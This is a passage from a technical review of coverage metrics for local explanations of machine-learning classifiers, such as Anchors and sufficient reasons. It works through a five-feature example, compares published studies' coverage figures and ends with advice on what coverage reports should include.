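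The closest equivalent in Hamming distance is the largest radius at which local precision is still 1. For {1} in the five-feature example, this radius is 1, because 10011, at distance 2 from x, fits the explanation but is in class 0. The radius has no limit for {1,2}, or for the explanation that names all five features, even though that one fits only 11111. This radius therefore measures how far from x an explanation remains reliable, whereas neighbourhood coverage measures how many nearby inputs the explanation fits. Trust regions and guarantee regions have the advantage of also working for explanations without an explicit scope, such as LIME's.

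### The coverage of a method

*Unifying VXAI* treats coverage as a property of a method. Its main coverage metric is "input coverage", the fraction of inputs for which the method returns a valid explanation. What counts as valid depends on the method. For LIME and similar methods, enough of the perturbed samples must fall in the class being explained or the opposite one. For a set of rules, at least one rule must apply to the input, and some authors also require that rule to predict the correct class. For explanations made up of typical examples, at least one example must be similar enough to the input.

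The deletion procedure finds a sufficient reason for every input in the five-feature example, so its input coverage is 100 per cent. A method that runs out of time on 11 of 100 inputs has input coverage of 89 per cent. Input coverage is useful when choosing software, but it doesn't measure how general the explanations are. A method that always returns the full list of features also has input coverage of 100 per cent, although each explanation fits only one input.

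The review also includes Anchors under input coverage, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. The connection between them is clearer for a set of anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a small set that together applies to as many validation cases as possible, so that a user can learn about the whole model from a few explanations. In the five-feature example, the rules {1,2} and {3,4,5} together fit 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 of the 32 inputs, or 34 per cent. Those 11 are all the inputs in class 1, so the two rules would cover 100 per cent of that class. "Output coverage" is a separate metric, the fraction of classes that a set of rules can predict. In this example it is one half, because neither rule predicts class 0.

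### Sufficiency and consistency

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures that sound similar to coverage but concern precision. For an input z drawn from the population in which people will use the model,

sufficiency = P(f(z) = f(x), given that the explanation of x fits z)

consistency = P(f(z) = f(x), given that the explainer returns the same explanation for z as for x)

Sufficiency is the same as precision in Anchors. If z is uniform over the Hamming ball, sufficiency is also the same as local precision, so the sufficiency of {1} in the five-feature example is 8/11 at radius 2.

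Consistency depends on what the explainer returns for other inputs. Suppose it returns {1} for every class 1 input in which feature 1 is 1, and names all five features for every other input. Every input that receives {1} is then in class 1, so the explanation's consistency is 100 per cent, even though its sufficiency is still 8/11. A user who sees only the explanation can infer the class, but would be wrong to expect class 1 whenever feature 1 is 1.

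Consistency can be measured even when it is unclear which inputs an explanation applies to. SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical SHAP explanations must get the same prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. They don't calculate its sufficiency, because there is no obvious way to decide whether one input's contributions apply to another.

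Sufficiency and consistency don't penalize narrow explanations. An explainer that names every feature scores perfectly on both, yet its explanations have the lowest possible neighbourhood coverage. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this narrowness matters in practice, because an outsider can't verify a black-box explainer's faithfulness from samples unless its explanations achieve some compression, which roughly means that many inputs share the same explanation.

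The table compares the measures and gives each one's result for {1,2} as an explanation of 11111. If a measure requires an explainer, the result is for one that always returns a sufficient reason.

| Measure | Inputs counted | Restricted to the class of x? | Meaning of "fits" | Depends on a radius? | Result for {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood coverage | Hamming ball around x | Yes | Matches x on S | Yes | 70% at radius 2 |
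| Anchors coverage | Draws from a perturbation distribution | No | Satisfies the rule | Only if the distribution does | 25% over all inputs, 44% at radius 2 |
| Dataset coverage | Recorded cases | Usually not | Satisfies the rule | No | Depends on the data |
| Set inclusion | All valid inputs | No, but compares only sufficient reasons | Matches x on S | No | No number, but no other sufficient reason subsumes it |
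| Size of a box | Whole input space or a dataset | No, but the explanation must hold in the box | Lies inside the box | No | 25% of all inputs |
| Size of a ball | Inputs around x | No, but the explanation must hold in the ball | Explanation is accurate there | The radius is the result | No limit |
| Input coverage of a method | Inputs the method should explain | No | Method returns a valid explanation | No | 100% for the explainer |
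| Sufficiency | Inputs that the explanation fits | No, it measures how many have that class | Matches x on S | Only if the distribution does | 100% |
| Consistency | Inputs that receive the same explanation | No, it measures how many have that class | Explainer returns the same explanation | Only if the distribution does | 100% |

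## Comparing explanations and explainers by coverage

Suppose we apply two explainers to the five-feature example. Both use the deletion procedure to find minimal sufficient reasons, but the forward explainer goes through the features from 1 to 5 and the backward explainer from 5 to 1. On average over the 11 inputs in class 1, the forward explainer's reasons cover 81 per cent of same-class neighbours within radius 2, and the backward explainer's cover 83 per cent.

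The difference between these averages comes from one input, which the averages alone don't show. Ten of the 11 inputs have only one minimal sufficient reason, so both explainers return it. On 11111, the forward explainer returns {3,4,5}, with a coverage of 40 per cent, and the backward explainer returns {1,2}, with 70 per cent. A useful comparison would report that the explainers differ on one input in 11, by 30 percentage points.

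Coverage also varies more between inputs than between these explainers. The backward explainer's scores range from 57 per cent for 01111 to 100 per cent for 11000. If we tested the forward explainer on 11000 and the backward explainer on 11111, the forward explainer would appear better, with 100 per cent coverage against 70. We should therefore test both explainers on the same inputs and, if the ball is too large to list, the same sample of neighbours. We can then calculate the difference between their scores for each input and average those differences.

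Explainers must also have the same precision for their coverage to be compared fairly. An explainer that returned {1} for 11111 would have 80 per cent coverage but only 73 per cent local precision. If all features are yes/no and both explainers return only sufficient reasons, comparing the lengths of the reasons gives the same ranking as coverage for each input, with less work.

None of the published comparisons below measures neighbourhood coverage. Each takes coverage over a different population, which affects what its results support.

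### Recorded cases and perturbed copies

The study by Rocha Filho and colleagues comes closest to measuring coverage over nearby inputs, because one of its two coverage scores uses inputs generated around the explained one. They use two methods to widen exact values into ranges. Onestep, the quicker one, widens each range as far as the guarantee allows before moving to the next, which can leave later features with no room to widen. Twostep first widens every range part of the way, then goes through them again.

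The experiments used 12 datasets with 4 to 34 numerical features. For each dataset, a linear classifier and a small neural network were trained on a quarter of the records, and their predictions for the rest were explained. Each explanation was scored by its dataset coverage and by the share of 100 perturbed copies of the explained input that it fits. Each copy shifts every feature of that input by a random amount of up to d.

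The 72.6 per cent gain mentioned in the first section comes from the neural network on one dataset, of glass types, where Onestep's explanations covered 1.46 records on average and Twostep's covered 2.52. These averages include the explained record, so the number of other records covered more than tripled, from 0.46 to 1.52. Both ways of stating the gain are correct, but they give very different impressions, so the counts are more informative. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the neural-network explanations from both methods covered an average of 1.00 to 1.07 records, so they applied to almost no records other than the one they explained.

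Results varied more for the linear classifiers. On a banknote dataset, average coverage rose from 36 to 51 of 1,372 records. On a dataset about students' knowledge, it fell by about 1 per cent; Twostep covered more records than Onestep for 60 inputs, fewer for 89 and the same number for 154.

Perturbed copies can show differences in coverage that a small dataset doesn't. For the neural network trained on breast cancer data, Twostep covered more records than Onestep for only two inputs, but more perturbed copies for 136 inputs.

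The perturbation size, d, is critical, however. Rocha Filho and colleagues warn that if d is too large, particularly with many features, both methods may cover none of the copies. If d is too small and there are few features, both may cover all of them. The researchers scaled all features from 0 to 1 and set d to 0.1 for most datasets, but to 0.001 for the two with 30 and 34 features.

A copy has to fall inside every range at once, so coverage falls quickly as an explanation gains ranges. If each range independently contains half of the shifted values, an explanation with two ranges covers about 25 copies out of 100. One with ten ranges covers 0.1 on average, so most samples of 100 would give a score of zero. In a Hamming ball, the constant-class baseline also falls quickly as the radius grows. With 34 yes/no features and a reason that names 15 of them, it is 57 per cent at radius 1, 5 per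 cent at radius 5 and 0.2 per cent at radius 10. Reducing d avoids the zero scores, but scores at d = 0.001 and d = 0.1 aren't comparable because they describe very different neighbourhoods.

The study also shows why the width of the ranges is a poor substitute for coverage. For one iris flower, Twostep narrowed the sepal width range by raising its minimum from 2.51 to 2.84 cm. This allowed it to raise the maximum petal length from 1.40 to 1.73 cm and the maximum petal width from 0.30 to 0.38 cm. The new explanation covered 13 flowers instead of eight. With the linear classifier, the average range across all the explained flowers narrowed by about 1 per cent, while average coverage rose by about 15 per cent.

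### Coverage at different levels of precision

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) measured how the coverage of Anchors rules changes with the required precision. They trained a random forest on each of four public health datasets, with 520 to 26,284 records, and explained its predictions for test records. They report dataset coverage, which ignores the predicted class. They also added slight random noise to each explained input, ran Anchors again and scored the difference between the two rules' features from 0 (the same features) to 1 (none in common).

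Each cell gives the averages for required precisions of 90, 95 and 99 per cent.

| Dataset | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Conditions per rule | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 96 / 97 / 99 | 29 / 24 / 19 | 2.35 / 2.81 / 3.65 | 0.39 / 0.40 / 0.47 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91 / 94 / 96 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 11.01 / 13.89 / 16.89 | 0.54 / 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Breast cancer | 99 / 99 / 100 | 22 / 22 / 18 | 2.03 / 2.05 / 2.37 | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.70 |
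| Early diabetes | 93 / 99 / 100 | 36 / 21 / 19 | 2.12 / 3.22 / 3.60 | 0.33 / 0.45 / 0.47 |

Moving from the loosest to the strictest precision requirement lengthened the rules and lowered coverage on every dataset. For retinopathy, the average precision fell short of the two stricter requirements, so Anchors evidently couldn't meet them for some patients, even with very long rules. The forest was much less accurate on that dataset, at 68 per cent compared with at least 97 per cent on the others. The low coverage may therefore be due more to a complicated model than to Anchors. Qureshi and colleagues tested other explainers but measured coverage only for Anchors, so these figures compare settings of one explainer.

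Coverage of all records and coverage of one class are different measures. A rule's coverage of its class equals its dataset coverage times its precision, divided by the class's share of all records. For example, a rule with 22 per cent dataset coverage and 99 per cent precision covers 36 per cent of its class if the class contains 60 per cent of the records, but 54 per cent if it contains 40 per cent.

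In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) compared their method of the same name with Anchors on classifiers of three-dimensional shapes. Each shape was represented by a set of points, called a point cloud, which they divided into 16 or 40 regions depending on the dataset. MiSS searches for a small set of regions that preserves the prediction at least 85 per cent of the time when random patches from other shapes replace the remaining regions. To measure coverage, they sampled random sets of regions and counted how many contained every region in the explanation. This measure applies to partly replaced versions of a shape, not to other shapes or a fixed Hamming ball, and does not take the predicted class into account.

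| Dataset and classifier | Anchors precision | Anchors coverage | MiSS precision | MiSS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 59% | 35% | 87% | 15% |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 83% | 37% | 90% | 32% |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 94% | 50% | 95% | 45% |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 96% | 49% | 97% | 46% |

Anchors had higher coverage in all four cases, and MiSS had higher precision. In the first row, the Anchors explanations preserved the prediction only 59 per cent of the time, so their extra coverage is hardly an advantage. A fair comparison would measure the coverage of both methods at the same precision.

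These coverage figures may also add little information beyond the lengths of the explanations. Xing and Lagniez list a masking probability of one half. If the random sets keep each region independently with that probability, an explanation with s regions has an expected coverage of 2^−s, regardless of the classifier. One region gives 50 per cent, two give 25 and three give 12.5. The ShapeNet results would be expected if most explanations contained a single region. Xing and Lagniez also tested MiSS on ten tabular datasets, and its coverage was between 47 and 51 per cent on eight of them, which fits the same pattern.

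### Pooling different kinds of cases

Canizales and colleagues measured individual coverage within groups of up to 700 images that shared a true label and a prediction. They included an image only if keeping all its concepts preserved the prediction under every erasure method they used for that model. Within a group, a few explanations covered many images and many others covered very few. In each of the four groups they discuss in most detail, there was at least one erasure method for which five or fewer explanations together covered every image.

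Pooling several groups lowered coverage partly because of arithmetic. Suppose an explanation covers 80 per cent of correctly classified ships and no correctly classified deer. In a pool with equal numbers of both, its coverage is 40 per cent. If it covered 80 per cent of the deer too, its coverage would stay at 80 per cent. The drop to 40 per cent shows that the explanation is specific to ships, but doesn't make it a worse explanation for a ship.

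Neighbourhood coverage avoids mixing inputs with different predicted classes, but it can still group inputs that receive the same class for different reasons. For 11111 at radius 2, the reasons {1,2} and {3,4,5} together cover all ten same-class inputs, but neither covers them all alone.

### Explainers that change their answers

When coverage is measured by rerunning the explainer on each input and comparing the explanations it returns, the score depends on how stable the explainer is. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) shows how large this effect can be. It compares Anchors with Sufficient Rules, a method that uses a random forest to find short rules that preserve a prediction with high probability.

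One experiment took 100 test records from each of three datasets, made 50 slightly noisy copies of each record, and counted the different rules each method returned.

| Dataset | Anchors | Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 10 | 1.5 |
| NHANES I (health) | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Employee attrition | 14 | 1.1 |

On COMPAS, Anchors returned seven different rules on average even without noise, so most of the variety on that dataset seems to come from random sampling inside Anchors rather than from changes in the input. Later versions of the software may behave differently.

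If a neighbourhood consists entirely of exact copies of x, any explanation of x fits all of them, so coverage on the fit reading is 100 per cent. If the explainer picks at random from seven equally likely rules, each rerun has a one in seven chance of returning the same rule, so coverage on the rerun reading is about 14 per cent. The rerun score here reflects the explainer's randomness and doesn't measure how general the rule is.

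Anchors' own sampling may also explain some of the change that the healthcare study measured under noise. For breast cancer, the average change score was at least 0.70, and most rules had only two conditions. Two such rules that share one feature score 0.67, so a typical rerun kept at most one of the two features. Running Anchors again without noise would show how much of this change came from sampling.

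An incomplete search can also lower a rerun score. For correctly classified pictures of cars, one algorithm used by Canizales and colleagues found an average of 43 sufficient sets of concepts per picture within its search limit. A second algorithm tested the sets found for each picture on all the others, which raised the average to 548. The first search had missed most of the explanations that the pictures shared.

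Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* that equally reasonable choices of neighbourhood size, shape and sampling method can also produce different rules for the same input. In Greg's college application, for example, the shortest reason gains a condition when the radius grows from 1 to 2.

Their experiment measures a related problem, contradictions between the rules for different records. Two rules contradict each other near a record if they predict different classes and a large enough share of the nearby records covered by either rule are covered by both. They used an explainer called LUX to generate one rule per record in six datasets, and tested 1,350 combinations of dataset and neighbourhood settings. The contradiction score averaged 0.0254, where 0 means no contradictions. This is evidence that local rules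 can conflict, but it doesn't show how often the rule for one input changes when the neighbourhood does.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a coverage figure, and how leaving out each item can mislead.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Radius | An author can choose the radius that favours one explanation. In the five-feature example, {3} beats {1,2} at radius 1 and loses to it at radius 3. |
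| Distance | Giving one feature extra weight can raise a score. Doubling the weight of "stable income" raises Ana's from 70 to 80 per cent. |
| Encoding | Splitting or merging categories changes which inputs count as neighbours, even if the model makes the same decisions. |
| Valid inputs | Impossible combinations can reverse a ranking, as in the example of the premium account. |
| Same-class count | A score of 100 per cent may mean that x is the only input of its class in the ball. |
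| Precision | An explanation can gain coverage by also fitting inputs of other classes. |
| Explanation length | A difference that comes entirely from length can look like independent evidence of generality. |
| Baseline | A high score may be what any explanation of that length would get at that radius. |
| Interval | With 100 sampled neighbours, an estimate of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 61 to 79, so a small lead may be chance. |

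If the coverage figure comes from a complete count, the report should note this instead of giving an interval. If it comes from a sample, the report should give both the interval and the number of same-class neighbours in the sample.

Comparisons of explainers also need to report which inputs each explainer explained and how many it failed on. An explainer that runs out of time on difficult inputs may have higher average coverage simply because those inputs are missing from the average. It is safest to compare averages over the inputs that both explainers completed and to report each explainer's failures separately.

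A report of the comparison at the start of this section could read: "We explained all 11 inputs in class 1 of a model with five yes/no features and counted every input within Hamming distance 2. All combinations of values are valid. Every explanation was a sufficient reason, with a precision of 100 per cent. The explainers differed only on 11111, which has ten inputs of its class within that distance, including itself. The backward explainer's reason has two features and covers 70 per cent of these (baseline 44 per cent). The forward explainer's reason has three features and covers 40 per cent (baseline 25 per cent)."

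### Whether higher coverage is better

A reason with higher coverage applies to more of the cases a user is likely to see next. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, describe a conflict between accuracy, which favours specialized rules, and explainability, which favours general ones. On this view, a correct explanation still partly falls short if it applies to almost nobody.

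However, the easiest way to increase a rule's coverage is to use fewer conditions. In Amoukou and Brunel's comparison, Anchors rules for employee attrition applied to 74 per cent of unseen records on average, the highest figure for Anchors on the three datasets. These rules used an average of 0.82 features. Since a rule can't use part of a feature, at least 18 per cent of them must have used none. Such a rule applies to every record and gives no reason for the prediction. It can still have high precision if the model predicts the same class for nearly every record, which is probably what happened here.

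A narrow reason can also be the right one for an unusual input. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a stable income and low debt, and also anyone with savings, a guarantor and a long tenancy. This is the five-feature model with renamed features. Ben meets every condition except stable income, so he is the input 01111. The only minimal sufficient reason for his approval is "savings, a guarantor and a long tenancy", which covers four of the seven approved inputs within radius 2, or 57 per cent. "Savings" alone covers six of the seven, but it also fits five rejected inputs, so its precision is only 6/11. Ben needs the narrower reason because, if he passed on the broader one, a friend with savings might wrongly expect approval.

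High coverage also doesn't make a reason sensible. Canizales and colleagues found irrelevant concepts in some of the explanations with the highest coverage. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the top five explanations for one model's correct classifications of annual crops in satellite images. An auditor would want to know about a strange reason that applies widely, but a user might take its coverage as a sign of quality.

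Sometimes reducing coverage improves a set of explanations. When two rules contradicted each other, Bobek and Mozolewski added a condition to the over-general one to separate the disputed records. Adding a condition can only reduce a rule's coverage. The contradiction score fell by 10.6 per cent on average, while the accuracy of the combined rules hardly changed. In another test, on coal-mining machinery, they narrowed rules that conflicted with expert-written rules. Contradictions fell by 69 per cent and the accuracy score rose by 15 per cent.

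There is less evidence about how people use narrow and broad reasons. If broad reasons are easier to understand because they are shorter, they could increase the over-generalization that Xuan and colleagues observed in their user study. Bobek and Mozolewski also argue that leaving the neighbourhood out of an explanation makes a local rule look universal, but they didn't test this on users. By contrast, the Anchors user study counted how often participants felt able to predict the model's output, which is useful only if their predictions are also correct.

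None of these studies isolates the effect of coverage. To do that, researchers could show each participant one of two correct reasons for the same decision, matched for length and difficulty but with different coverage. Participants would predict the model's decisions for nearby inputs or answer "I don't know". Half would also see the coverage figure. The results would show whether broader reasons lead to more correct predictions or only more confident ones, and whether the figure helps people recognize where a reason stops applying.

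Until such evidence exists, a sensible approach is to set a minimum precision and then use coverage to choose between reasons for the same input that meet it. Low coverage shouldn't count against an explainer if no broader reason is precise enough. The explainer can return a second reason instead, as with {1,2} and {3,4,5} for 11111.
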